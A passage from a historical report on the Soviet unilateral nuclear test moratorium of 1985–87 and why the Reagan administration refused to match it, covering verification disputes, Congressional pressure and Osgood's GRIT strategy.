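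### From a joint offer to a halt alone

On 10 June 1985 Gorbachev wrote to President Ronald Reagan that ending nuclear tests would help the arms talks in Geneva. He proposed that the two countries bring into force the 1974 treaty and its 1976 companion on peaceful nuclear explosions, and restart talks with Britain on a complete ban. He also wanted all the nuclear powers to join a moratorium "as soon as possible". His remarks on testing took up one paragraph of a very long letter. Secretary of State George Shultz remarked in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan* that at first glance the letter contained nothing particularly new.

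Jack Matlock (1985), who handled Soviet affairs on the National Security Council staff, noted in *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev* on 18 July that Reagan had still not replied after more than five weeks. On 28 July Gorbachev told Reagan privately that the Soviet Union would stop testing on its own, and he announced it publicly the next day. Safronchuk (1985), a Soviet diplomat, circulated the statement at the United Nations in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. The halt would begin on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and run until 1 January 1986, and it would continue after that if the United States also refrained from testing.

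The promise covered all nuclear explosions, including those for peaceful purposes such as engineering. Peaceful explosions make up 156 of the 727 in Atomic Archive's *Soviet Union's Nuclear Tests*.

The American government had a day's warning of Gorbachev's announcement and used it to make an offer of its own, inviting a Soviet team to observe and measure a test in Nevada, as Bidgood and Revill recount in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (2026), a study for the United Nations. A White House spokesman told reporters about the invitation just before the announcement. American officials thought Gorbachev was grandstanding, and the Soviet news agency Tass called the invitation a distraction.

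### Fixed terms and triggers

For the first five months, the Soviet promise to halt testing did not depend on what the United States did. American restraint was a condition only for continuing the halt after 1 January. The United States tested on 14 August, eight days into the halt, and eight more times before the end of the year, but these tests did not release Moscow from its promise.

A fixed term of this kind gives the rival time to consider joining, but the government that declared the halt must decide again as each announced end date approaches, and it may take the blame if it lets the halt lapse. In a halt with a trigger, the government sets no end date and promises not to test until the rival takes a specified action, usually a test of its own. This shifts the blame to the rival but also lets the rival choose when the halt ends. Eisenhower's offer of 1958 had combined a fixed term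 with a trigger, while the Soviet pledge of 1959 had only a trigger.

Gorbachev switched between the two:

| From | Soviet commitment | American tests in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August 1985 | No tests before 1 January 1986, or for longer if the United States stops | 9 |
| 1 January 1986 | No promise | 0 |
| 15 January 1986 | No tests through 31 March, or for longer if the United States stops | 1 |
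| 1 April 1986 | No tests until the next American one | 1 |
| 11 April 1986 | No promise | 2 |
| 14 May 1986 | No tests through 6 August | 5 |
| 7 August 1986 | No promise | 0 |
| 18 August 1986 | No tests before 1 January 1987 | 6 |
| 1 January 1987 | No tests until the first American one of the year | 1 |
| 4 February 1987 | No promise; first Soviet test on 26 February | 1 |

As in 1958–61, the halt sometimes continued when no promise was in force. Three times during 1986, a Soviet promise ran out before Gorbachev announced the next one, and the Soviet Union did not test in any of the gaps.

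The January extension was part of a much larger proposal to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2000. Gorbachev switched to a trigger in mid-March, after the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania asked him to continue the halt at least until his next summit with Reagan. He replied that the Soviet Union would hold no tests after 31 March "until the U.S.A. carries out its first nuclear explosion", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Extend A-Test Ban*. He also warned that he could not extend the halt "in perpetuity" and offered to let observers from both sides visit the sites of suspicious events. The White House answered that more American tests would be necessary in the near future.

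### Why Moscow kept extending

The next American test came on 22 March, before the moratorium's old term had run out. Two days later Gorbachev met a few senior colleagues to discuss leaving the moratorium. According to the meeting notes (Gorbachev Foundation, *Узкое совещание у М.С. Горбачева по поводу выхода из моратория*, 1986), he said that the other side was forcing the Soviet Union to end it, but that it had brought a "great political gain" and a wave of support around the world, so Moscow could not simply announce that it was over. He would explain the decision on television. The Soviet Union would not start testing immediately, to give the Americans one more chance, and would be ready to return to the moratorium any day if they stopped.

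Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the arms industry, said that the West was testing the Soviets' strength and that they should show their teeth. Gorbachev, more worried about appearances, closed by telling his colleagues to make sure nobody could say the Russians had merely paused to prepare new explosions.

Gorbachev's speech on 29 March was less final than his private statements had been. He said the halt would continue as long as the United States held no more tests, and he offered to meet Reagan in Europe to discuss testing alone. Reagan refused at once. The United States tested again on 10 April, and the next day the Soviet government declared itself "free from the unilateral commitment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing*. A White House spokesman said the announcement would not change the American schedule.

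The condition for resuming tests had now been met, but the Soviet Union still did not test. An American explosion allowed Moscow to resume testing but did not require it to, and every reason Gorbachev had given in March for waiting still applied. Lack of preparation probably does not explain the delay, because the White House said in April that the Soviets had been preparing to test for some time.

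On 26 April a reactor at the Chernobyl power station exploded. In mid-May, in his first address to the country about the disaster, Gorbachev also extended the moratorium until 6 August. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning* (1986) gave the official toll then as nine dead, 299 in hospital and 92,000 evacuated. A Soviet nuclear explosion would have been very hard to defend while radioactive material from the reactor was still spreading.

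The August extension had more to do with diplomacy. On 18 August, twelve days after the previous term had expired, Gorbachev extended the halt to the end of the year and challenged Reagan to sign a test ban at a summit before then. He said he wanted a ban because without tests neither side could improve its weapons. He also mentioned "the tone of alarm" in letters from Soviet citizens who thought the halt was endangering the country (Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*, 1986). American government analysts who monitored foreign broadcasts noted his unusual efforts to justify himself to the Soviet public and suggested that he might be facing pressure at home to resume testing (FBIS, 1986).

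The March notes suggest that Gorbachev had mixed motives. The first benefit he listed was political, though later in the same meeting, in what reads like a rehearsal for his speech, he said that propaganda had been the last thing on their minds. He also told his colleagues that the Americans feared the Soviet economy most of all, and that they should do everything possible to avoid ruining the country further through defense spending. If he believed this, he had good reason to want a mutual halt. But while the United States kept testing, each extension brought mainly publicity, and the military disadvantage of not testing was growing.

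### The plan of December 1986

On 8 December 1986 seven senior officials sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a secret proposal for ending the moratorium. They included Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, Defense Minister Sergei Sokolov, KGB chief Viktor Chebrikov and Zaikov. The committee approved it within a week. An English translation appears in the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986).

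The officials counted 23 American tests during the halt. They thought the halt had been of great political importance even though the United States had refused to join, but that abstaining any longer "might cause harm to our security". They mentioned no weapon that needed testing. They also expected "certain political costs" from continuing the halt but did not explain them. Looking weak at home was probably one of them, given the letters Gorbachev had talked about in August.

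The officials planned to end the halt while keeping the diplomatic credit for it. The Soviet Union would resume testing only after the first American test of 1987, and would stop again at any time if the United States announced that it was stopping. It would offer to begin full-scale negotiations immediately and to settle the problem in stages. In 1987 it would hold only about as many tests as it had before the halt, which the officials thought would allow it "to retain the positive foreign policy result".

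The last condition was the most unusual. A burst of tests like the one in 1961 would have convinced many people that the Soviets had used this halt, too, to prepare for more tests. Gorbachev had worried about this in March.

The trigger, by contrast, was almost certain to be met soon. The United States had been testing about once every three weeks, so Moscow could expect to be free to resume testing within a month or so of the new year. The officials stated that the purpose of declaring these conditions was "to exert further pressure on the US". They suggested releasing the statement on a Thursday, either 11 or 18 December, because they believed the Western media analysed world events most fully at the end of the week. They also proposed giving advance notice to Soviet allies, the six countries that had appealed to Gorbachev, the Non-Aligned Movement and the heads of the United Nations and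 its atomic energy agency.

When the committee approved the plan on 14 December, only the later date was left, and the government issued its statement on the 18th. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet N-tests to resume* (1986) mentioned American press reports that the first test of the new year would be on 29 January. The White House dismissed the Soviet decision as irrelevant to American policy.

### February 1987

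The test took place a few days later than the press had predicted. Some newspapers dated it to 2 February and others to 4 February, but the official American list of tests puts it on 3 February. Two days later the Soviet Union announced that its moratorium had ended, according to a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) chronology. The United States tested again on 11 February.

NZPA-AP's *Soviets to resume N-testing* reported that, shortly before the Soviet test, the authorities told a group of American scientists at the site to switch off their instruments for at least three days. The scientists were there under a private monitoring agreement. The test took place on the morning of 26 February 1987 at the Semipalatinsk range in Kazakhstan, with a yield of less than 20 kilotons. Western experts dated the previous Soviet test to 25 July 1985, 19 months earlier.

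Major General Gely Batenin, speaking for the Defense Ministry, said that the test was not the first in a series and was meant to provide basic research data. He blamed Washington for the resumption. "The button which controls our test ranges is over there", he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Test Not Part of Series* (1987). The trigger had been designed to support this argument. The argument was true of the December announcement, but an American test in April 1986 had met the same condition and the Soviet Union had not resumed testing.

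*End to Soviet test ban*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes a well-placed Soviet source who explained the test differently, calling it a "political explosion" meant mostly for a domestic audience. The source said that both civilians and the military had become uneasy about the halt, and that Gorbachev needed to show strength while he pushed through contested economic and political reforms. Batenin, who had reason to defend the halt, admitted that it had come close to upsetting the military balance. The two accounts are compatible, and both fit the December plan, which listed security and political costs as separate reasons for resuming.

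The United States had never stopped testing, so the Soviet Union could not gain a head start by resuming. It therefore had little to gain from surprise and could give ten weeks' notice, compared with two days in 1961.

The Soviet Union tested somewhat faster after the moratorium than before it. Atomic Archive counts 107 Soviet tests in 1981–85, or about 23 a year up to the start of the halt. By 18 September 1987 the Soviet Union had tested 16 times since February, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. That is about 28 a year. The 16 tests cast doubt on Batenin's claim that February's explosion was not the first in a series, but the pace was close enough to the earlier level to fit the December plan.

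Testing then slowed. The Soviet Union conducted only 49 tests in 1986–90, so the average fell to about ten a year after September 1987. Unlike all sides after the first moratorium, it never made up for the tests it had missed. Gorbachev's halt explains only part of the slowdown. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2026), in *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*, points to mass protests in Kazakhstan in 1989, after an underground test leaked radioactivity.

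### How many American tests?

Accounts of the halt give several figures for the American tests held during it. The secret December proposal had 23, the Soviet government's public statement ten days later had 24, and Batenin in February had 26. Bidgood and Revill write of more than 20. The official American list, which covers every test from 1945 to 1992, shows that the Soviet figures were all correct when Soviet officials gave them:

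| Up to | American tests since 6 August 1985 | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 1986 | 23 | 23 |
| 18 December 1986 | 24 | 24 |
| 26 February 1987 | 26 | 26 |

The first two figures differ because of a test on 13 December, and the last includes the two tests of February 1987. Different counting rules would give other totals. Two of the 26 were joint tests with Britain. The test on 3 February 1987 fired three devices simultaneously in the same hole, so counting devices would give 28.

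Batenin said the Americans had not announced four of their tests. If so, the Soviet Union found out about them anyway and got the total exactly right, which suggests that it monitored Nevada very well.

### What the halt left behind

The moratorium produced no joint halt and no new legal limit on testing while it lasted. In July 1986, however, Soviet and American experts began meeting in Geneva to discuss testing, and held six rounds of talks over the following year. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to open full-scale negotiations in stages by 1 December. In the first stage, they would try to find a way to verify the 150-kiloton limit in the 1974 treaty so that both countries could ratify it.

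The treaty had been stuck in the Senate for years amid arguments over Soviet cheating, as Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* notes. Part of the problem was that explosions in Kazakhstan produced stronger seismic signals than explosions of the same size in Nevada. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield three- or fourfold, so a test within the limit could look like a flagrant violation. American analysts knew they had to correct for this but disagreed about how much.

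The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 addressed this by letting each country measure an explosion at the other's test site. Teams visited the two sites in January. On 17 August, Soviet scientists measured Kearsarge, an American explosion of between 100 and 150 kilotons about 2,000 feet under the Nevada desert. In September, the Soviet Union fired its own device in Kazakhstan with American scientists present. One method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads through the rock, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. Scientists could compare this result with the seismic signal to work out the correction for each site. The two governments agreed on new verification rules, ratified the treaty in 1990, and brought it into force that December.

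Several scholars give the moratorium some credit for what followed. Bidgood and Revill, who quote the three books cited below, think it helped revive the subject of testing limits and so prepared the ground for the experiment and the ratification. Alan Collins, in *GRIT, Gorbachev, and the End of the Cold War* (1998), argues that Soviet persistence in the face of American refusal "did begin to dismantle Western suspicion". (GRIT is a strategy of making small concessions that invite a reply.) Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, in *Three-Way Street* (1990), find that the halt improved the Soviet Union's image with the American public, American allies and a few officials in the Reagan administration. Raymond Garthoff, in *The Great Transition* (1994), writes that Gorbachev's determination to resume dialogue laid the foundation for later summits and for the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range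 missiles.

Garthoff is describing Gorbachev's whole policy, of which the halt was one part, so his judgment is weak evidence about the halt itself. Goldstein and Freeman's claim about allies fits public opinion better than government policy. On 12 December 1986, for example, a member of Parliament asked the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, whether she would urge Gorbachev to extend the halt. She said no, and that talks on a test ban would be premature (Hansard, 1986).

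There is also good evidence that the steps on testing could have come without the halt. Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites in September 1984, almost a year before the halt began. Matlock's memorandum shows that the State Department was already preparing the invitation to Soviet experts by 18 July 1985, before anyone in Washington had heard of a Soviet moratorium. In a statement that December, the White House said it hoped the visit "might set in motion a process" of cooperation on testing limits (Reagan Library 1985), and the process of 1986–90 looked much like the one it had in mind. In his letter of June 1985, Gorbachev had asked for the 1974 treaty to come into force.

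The Joint Verification Experiment could not have taken place under a mutual moratorium, because it required each country to set off a large nuclear explosion. The 1987 talks were possible because Moscow had agreed to work in stages and no longer insisted that testing stop first. Gorbachev told his colleagues in March 1986 that he wanted to negotiate even if both sides were testing, so this change had begun during the Soviet moratorium.

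The thaw in relations had other causes too. On 26 February 1987, the day the Soviet Union resumed testing, the Politburo, the party's top leadership, discussed how to advance the arms talks. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, suggested separating the Soviet SS-20 missiles from the rest of the package, according to the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987). The missile treaty that Garthoff mentions resulted from that separation and involved far larger concessions than a pause in testing.

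Still, the halt seems to have had some effect in Washington. Two weeks after Gorbachev's announcement, Reagan asked his officials what else the United States could propose on testing limits. In early 1986 the House of Representatives voted for test-ban talks, and Reagan complained that the vote undercut his negotiators. Both events suggest that the halt made testing limits harder for American officials to ignore, though neither shows that they had come to trust the Soviet Union. The halt may have brought the expert meetings forward by some months. The verification work and the ratification would probably have followed anyway once Gorbachev was willing to accept the American approach.

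## Why did the United States refuse to match the Soviet halt?

Ronald Reagan rejected a test ban in August 1982, three years before Gorbachev offered one, by signing National Security Decision Directive 51. This secret order still set American policy on testing when the Soviet halt began. After Gorbachev's offer, American officials also objected that the Soviet Union had just finished its own tests, that it wanted to block American missile defenses and new warheads, that nobody could verify a halt, and that Moscow had used the last halt to prepare for a burst of explosions. Each objection had some merit, but a better Soviet offer could have met only some of them.

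### Did deterrence depend on testing?

In the 1982 directive, preserved in *CHRON August 1985 (4)*, a folder of White House papers at the Reagan Library, Reagan called testing "indispensable to a credible nuclear deterrent" and told his officials not to resume talks with Moscow and London on a complete ban. He kept a ban as a long-term goal, for a time when the country depended less on nuclear weapons. The instructions for the policy review behind the directive had raised the possibility of renegotiating the 1974 treaty to let each side hold a few tests a year above the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. Reagan did not pursue that, but he left open the option of larger tests if an urgent need arose.

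President Reagan reaffirmed the policy of continued testing on 23 December 1985 in White House Directive 203, *Nuclear Testing Limitation*. As long as the United States and its allies relied on nuclear weapons for their security, he wrote, "we will have to conduct nuclear tests". The following August, Charles Redman of the State Department told reporters that a moratorium was "not in our security interests", according to the Los Angeles Times.

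Reagan's directive did not explain why a country with nuclear weapons must keep exploding them. Everyone agreed that designers needed tests to develop new warheads, but weapons scientists disagreed about whether tests were also needed to keep old ones reliable. As warheads age, their chemical explosives break down and their metals corrode. In 1978 the directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, urged President Carter not to give up testing. Norris Bradbury, who had run Los Alamos for 25 years, wrote to Carter with two other weapons physicists, Carson Mark and Richard Garwin, that the stockpile could stay reliable without testing. Technicians could take warheads apart, check the components, and replace worn parts with new ones built to the original specifications.

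The argument resumed around the time of Gorbachev's halt, when members of Congress asked Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, to review the evidence. He concluded that the existing stockpile could do without tests. Livermore disagreed, and told Congress in 1987 that about a third of the designs deployed since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. Kidder answered that most of these designs had not been tested properly before deployment, many of them because they entered service around the time of the 1958–61 moratorium. If he was right, a halt is risky mainly for weapons deployed before their testing is finished.

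Even if the laboratories were right about reliability, it could account for only a few of their tests. In the 1980s they conducted nearly 20 tests a year, of which about one used a weapon from the existing stockpile. Most of the others helped to develop new weapons or measured the effects of radiation on military equipment. So the case for continuing to test at that pace rested mostly on new weapons, and on which side would lose more if work on them stopped.

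### Had the Soviet Union finished its tests?

In August 1985 Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would keep the United States from catching up, as Bidgood and Revill recount. The State Department had already sent this argument to every American embassy in a cable of 30 July, held in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear* folder. Officials reported a significant acceleration in Soviet testing, with several explosions in the past week alone, and thought Moscow had arranged its testing so that it would not need to test for five months. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, likewise complained in *The Nuclear Test Resolution* that Gorbachev had stopped only after completing his tests for the year.

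The Arms Control Association's yearly figures and the official American list can be used to check this:

| Period | Soviet tests | American tests, including joint tests with Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 27 | 20 |
| 1 January to 5 August 1985 | 10 | 9 |
| 6 August to 31 December 1985 | 0 | 9 |

At its 1984 pace, the Soviet Union would have held about 16 tests in 1985 by 5 August, but it held ten. In total, it had still held more than 250 fewer tests than the United States. But the cable was right about the last few weeks, because at least six of the ten tests took place between mid-June and 25 July. Soviet laboratories therefore had fresh results to work on, and a five-month halt would have done them little harm at first.

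But the halt went on for 19 months, and by 1986 Soviet officials were admitting that it put them at a military disadvantage. American analysts collected some of their remarks in a report in the Reagan Library's *USSR* folder on Gorbachev's speeches. Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, called the moratorium a "risky step" because a country that stopped alone weakened its defenses to some extent. General Nikolai Chervov of the Soviet General Staff said that a side that stopped testing fell "significantly behind". Alexander Bovin, a political commentator, said on television that he was "not very sure that our military comrades are happy about it". Officials had a reason to exaggerate the disadvantage, since it made the gesture look more generous. But the same worry appears in the secret plan of December 1986 for ending the halt, and the Soviet Union still had things to test, since it held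 16 tests in the seven months after it resumed.

Reagan had better evidence for his claim that the two countries were at different stages of modernization. Bidgood and Revill, drawing on the historian Pavel Podvig, describe a Soviet modernization program that began in the late 1970s and had slowed greatly by 1985. The Soviet Union started only one new strategic weapon program in the 1980s, for a version of its heavy SS-18 missile. The American modernization program, which dated from October 1981, was fully under way and included the B-1 bomber, the MX missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines. A mutual halt in 1985 would probably have disrupted more American work than Soviet work.

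On 5 August 1985 Reagan said that the United States would join a permanent test ban once it could match Moscow militarily, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* (1985). A White House spokesman quickly explained that the president was not proposing anything new. Reagan's condition was a problem because rivals seldom modernize at the same time. By the time the United States had finished its new weapons, the Soviet Union would probably have wanted to answer them, and could have used the same argument to delay a ban.

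### Missile defense and new warheads

Some American officials thought the Soviet halt was really aimed at the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the program Reagan had announced in 1983 to defend the country against nuclear missiles. Bidgood and Revill note that by September 1985 Reagan had written in his diary that he would not trade SDI away for Soviet weapons reductions.

One branch of SDI did depend on nuclear explosions. On 28 December 1985 the United States exploded a device called Goldstone under the Nevada desert. According to Time, it was meant to channel the energy of a nuclear blast into a beam of X-rays that could destroy a missile or warhead in flight. A test ban would have ended work on this X-ray laser, which never became a weapon. The ban would have affected the rest of SDI much less, because designers could develop ordinary lasers, sensors and interceptor rockets without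 nuclear explosions.

A Soviet paper on nuclear and space weapons partly supports the American suspicion. Soviet officials wrote it for Gorbachev's side before the October 1986 summit with Reagan at Reykjavik, Iceland. They explained how limits on testing could hold back American advantages in directed-energy weapons, such as the X-ray laser, and in "space-based strike systems". The paper shows that Moscow saw this benefit in 1986, but it is weaker evidence of why Gorbachev had stopped testing more than a year earlier, when he had several other reasons.

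The United States also had new warheads to protect, including one for the Trident II submarine missile, which was in development. Bidgood and Revill quote the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, who writes that Washington saw the moratorium as a "cynical attempt to blunt US nuclear plans". It probably was meant to blunt them, but Gorbachev openly gave this as a reason for a ban. The Soviet motive alone was not a reason to refuse, because any worthwhile halt would interfere with a rival's plans, and this one would have interfered with Soviet plans too. The administration still had to show that the United States would lose more than the Soviet Union, and it had a fair case because the United States was building much more.

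### Could anyone check a halt?

In July 1985, the State Department publicly justified the refusal by saying that "serious limitations" in monitoring could let significant secret tests go undetected. The worry about muffled explosions in large cavities had persisted since 1959. But seismologists had much better methods by 1985, and *Time* reported that instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect most underground nuclear explosions.

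On 5 December 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that if the United States joined the halt, American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to resolve questions about cheating. *Time* called the proposal deliberately vague, but it drew attention in Washington, and 46 senators, 12 of them Republicans, wrote to Reagan that month urging him to resume talks on a test ban. Reagan sent Gorbachev a letter that his own aides called conciliatory, and suggested that experts from the two sides meet.

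The directive behind that letter was less conciliatory. Reagan's experts could discuss the Soviet proposals, but their objective was to find ways to verify the 1974 treaty and its companion on peaceful explosions. They were also to repeat the invitation to measure a test in Nevada. Reagan thus answered Gorbachev's offer to let inspectors confirm that nobody was testing with an offer to let them measure the size of the tests.

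#### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The NRDC, an American environmental group, took up Gorbachev's offer of openness before the American government did. On 28 May 1986 it signed an agreement in Moscow with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that allowed each side to place three seismic stations near the other's main test site, in Kazakhstan and Nevada. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, led the project, and American university seismologists supplied much of the expertise. Von Hippel credits Evgeny Velikhov, Gorbachev's science adviser, with arranging it on the Soviet side.

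By mid-July the first station was recording at Karkaralinsk, a small town west of the Semipalatinsk range. Two more followed, at Bayanaul and Karasu. Because the Soviet Union was not testing, the scientists recorded earthquakes, quarry blasts and background ground motion. From these records they learned how well the local rock carried seismic waves and how small an explosion the stations could detect. In September 1987 Soviet engineers set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons (0.01 and 0.02 kilotons) for them to record.

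The project was not enough to verify a ban. Three stations near one test site could not monitor the whole Soviet Union, and the Soviet government could restrict their use, as it did before its February 1987 test. But the administration could no longer say that Moscow would never allow American monitoring equipment near a test site.

#### The rock under Semipalatinsk

Reagan's officials also distrusted a halt because they believed the Soviet Union was already cheating on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit. In an August 1985 summary, the White House described Soviet tests as "likely violations" of that treaty. It also accused Moscow of violating the 1963 treaty, which forbids underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The Soviet Union also complained about American tests, including one held on 2 April 1985.

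The charge about the 150-kiloton limit depended on how analysts allowed for the stronger seismic signals from Kazakhstan. The upper mantle under Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the energy in seismic waves, while the colder mantle under eastern Kazakhstan lets more of it through. According to the magnitude formulas for the two sites, a 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1, so analysts who applied the Nevada formula to it would estimate a yield of about 470 kilotons.

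For years many American analysts did not correct enough for this. Early in 1986 the CIA adopted a method that lowered its estimates of Soviet yields. Two years later the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. The administration's charge was probably wrong, although the yield estimates really were uncertain.

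The dispute was also a poor argument against a complete halt. To enforce a 150-kiloton limit, analysts have to measure yield accurately, which is hard without knowing the local rock, but under a total ban they need only establish that a nuclear explosion took place. The cold rock of Kazakhstan, which made Soviet yields easy to overestimate, would also have made secret tests there easier to detect.

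### The memory of 1961

Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, writes in his memoirs that many officials remembered how the first moratorium ended and were determined "never to be taken in again". Kennedy had been similarly determined in 1962. In the July 1985 cable, the State Department told its embassies that Moscow had used the first moratorium to prepare in secret for the largest test series ever, and warned that Gorbachev could also resume testing on an accelerated schedule. The department added that the Soviet Union had kept deploying medium-range missiles during its more recent moratoria on deploying them.

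American officials knew how unprepared the United States had been when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the Special Coordination Committee Working Group on Nuclear Testing*, from the Carter administration, states that the American weapons program had declined so much that it took "well over a year" to hold a significant development test. This seems exaggerated, because Operation Dominic began less than eight months after the Soviet Union resumed and included tests of new designs. Still, the paper's concern about the laboratories as well as the test site was justified.

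By 1985, a surprise resumption of testing would have gained the Soviet Union less than it had in 1961. Its long head start in 1961–62 had been in atmospheric tests, which the 1963 treaty had since banned, and the United States now had a permanent underground test site in Nevada with experienced crews. If the United States had matched the halt and kept that site ready, it could probably have resumed testing within weeks of a Soviet test. It would still have had to keep good designers at work during a long halt, which Kennedy had thought impossible.

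### How the offer arrived

The way Gorbachev made his offer gave American officials another reason to distrust it. He announced the halt publicly only a day after his private letter to Reagan, which Matlock later called "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected". In the public statement, reproduced by the United Nations (1985), Gorbachev called on the United States to stop testing on 6 August, which left it eight days to decide. The American embassy in Moscow reported that he seemed to have timed the announcement for the tenth anniversary of the Helsinki accords on European security, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and a coming conference on nuclear proliferation.

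White House staff drafted a reply in which Reagan said he had learned of the public announcement "with regret and some surprise" and complained that it seemed better suited to propaganda than to negotiation. In the draft, he also suggested that each leader name a representative to discuss testing privately and unofficially.

Washington was partly to blame for its surprise. As the embassy pointed out, Soviet officials had told an American research group in April that they would accept a moratorium starting on 6 August if the other nuclear powers did too. Gorbachev had said much the same in an interview in May, and had privately proposed a joint moratorium in his June letter to Reagan, who did not answer for weeks. But Gorbachev had not said before his public announcement that he would stop alone.

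The American counter-offer looked just as much like propaganda to Moscow. When Gorbachev's letter of 28 July arrived, officials hurried to send the invitation to Nevada so that they could announce it "as a counter to the Soviet ploy", in the words of a State Department memorandum. On 30 July the department sent its embassies a list of questions and answers, which gave "No" as the answer to whether the invitation was a response to the Soviet moratorium.

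That was true of the idea but not of the timing. Matlock had noted on 18 July that the State Department was working on the invitation, and the Joint Chiefs had commented on it in June. The Chiefs worried that Soviet scientists might measure a test and then announce that they had only confirmed what their instruments at home already showed. They also feared that Moscow could accuse the United States of bad faith if it invited the Soviets to bring any equipment they liked and then refused some of it for security reasons.

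The two governments' offers also addressed different problems. A Soviet visit to Nevada could have built some trust and helped with the 150-kiloton limit, but it would not have brought a halt closer. According to Time's *Disarming Tiff*, officials had hoped the fuss over their quick refusal would die down, but two weeks later people in the United States and abroad were still questioning it. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to discuss such initiatives privately before announcing them. In 1985 that might have led to earlier talks on verification, but it would hardly have changed Reagan's refusal to halt testing, because his policy had been in place since 1982.

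### Congress tries to force a halt

Congress had the power to match the Soviet halt without Reagan's agreement by cutting off the money for tests. In February 1986 the House of Representatives passed a resolution urging him to seek ratification of the 1974 and 1976 treaties and to resume talks on a complete ban, but it was nonbinding and he ignored it.

On 8 August the House went further, voting 234 to 155 to add a clause to the annual defense bill that would have denied money for tests above one kiloton during 1987. The restriction would apply only if the Soviet Union observed the same limit and accepted monitoring on its territory. The clause amounted to a conditional halt that exempted the small explosions that were hardest to detect. The Soviet Union was not testing at all and already had American seismometers near Semipalatinsk, so it might well have met the conditions.

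The clause never became law. The Republican-controlled Senate had not passed the same restriction, and the two chambers were still negotiating over the bill when Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to meet at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October. Reagan argued that the House was giving away what he would need to bargain with. A year earlier, the Heritage Foundation had attacked the nonbinding resolution on similar grounds, saying it would undermine the president at the Geneva summit. House Democratic leaders did not want to be blamed if the Reykjavik meeting failed, so they dropped the clause on 10 October, the day before the meeting began.

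In return, Reagan promised to ask the Senate to approve the two treaties in 1987, subject to better verification. He also promised to propose talks after ratification on further limits, tied to cuts in nuclear weapons. The summit ended without an agreement. The House had given up its strongest means of pressure for promises that were consistent with existing policy. The Senate did not approve the treaties until 1990.

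### What if verification had been perfect?

In the 1982 directive, Reagan cited doubts about monitoring but wrote that "even assuming Soviet compliance" a complete ban could create asymmetries in Moscow's favor. Perfect monitoring would have removed the risk of secret tests and the dispute over Soviet yields, but American designers would still have wanted to finish their new warheads and the X-ray laser, and laboratory directors would still have wanted tests to check old weapons. Better monitoring also would not have protected the United States if the Soviets had openly resumed testing, as they did in 1961.

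U.S. officials twice had to decide how much verification mattered. When Gorbachev offered inspections in December 1985, Reagan reaffirmed his policy without finding out how much inspection Moscow would accept. In 1990, the two governments agreed on verification rules that allowed the United States to ratify the 1974 treaty, but it continued to test until September 1992.

The concern about verification may still have been sincere. The August 1985 papers include a draft letter from Shultz to Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, proposing that each side's experts visit the other's test sites after the Geneva summit that November. If the experts found a reliable way to measure yields, the administration would send the treaties to the Senate and open talks on a lower limit, "at the lowest possible level consistent with verifiability and security". Two National Security Council officials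 warned in August that few arms control subjects had caused such heated fights between departments, so even this offer might not have survived. But it suggests that better verification could have led the Reagan administration to agree to smaller tests rather than a halt.

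## Which conditional halts to testing were matched, and what was different?

Twice, a rival matched a conditional halt to testing and the halt lasted. In June 1963 Kennedy pledged not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. In October 1991 Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing for a year. The United States had not joined his 1985–87 moratorium, but it followed this one a year later. Neither Washington nor Moscow has openly tested a nuclear weapon since. Some scholars explain the 1963 success with a theory that a psychologist published in 1962.

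### Osgood's recipe

Charles Osgood called his strategy "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction", or GRIT, and described it in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He thought Cold War rivals distrusted each other so much that each would read a single concession as a trick. A government that wanted to calm things down should therefore make a series of concessions:

1. Declare publicly that it is starting a policy of reducing tension.
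2. Announce each step before taking it, and invite the rival to reply in whatever way it likes.
3. Take the step on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing, and in a way the rival can check.
4. Go on taking small steps for some time if no reply comes.
5. Stay able to retaliate throughout, and answer a hostile move firmly but without escalating.
6. Take a somewhat larger step once the rival replies.

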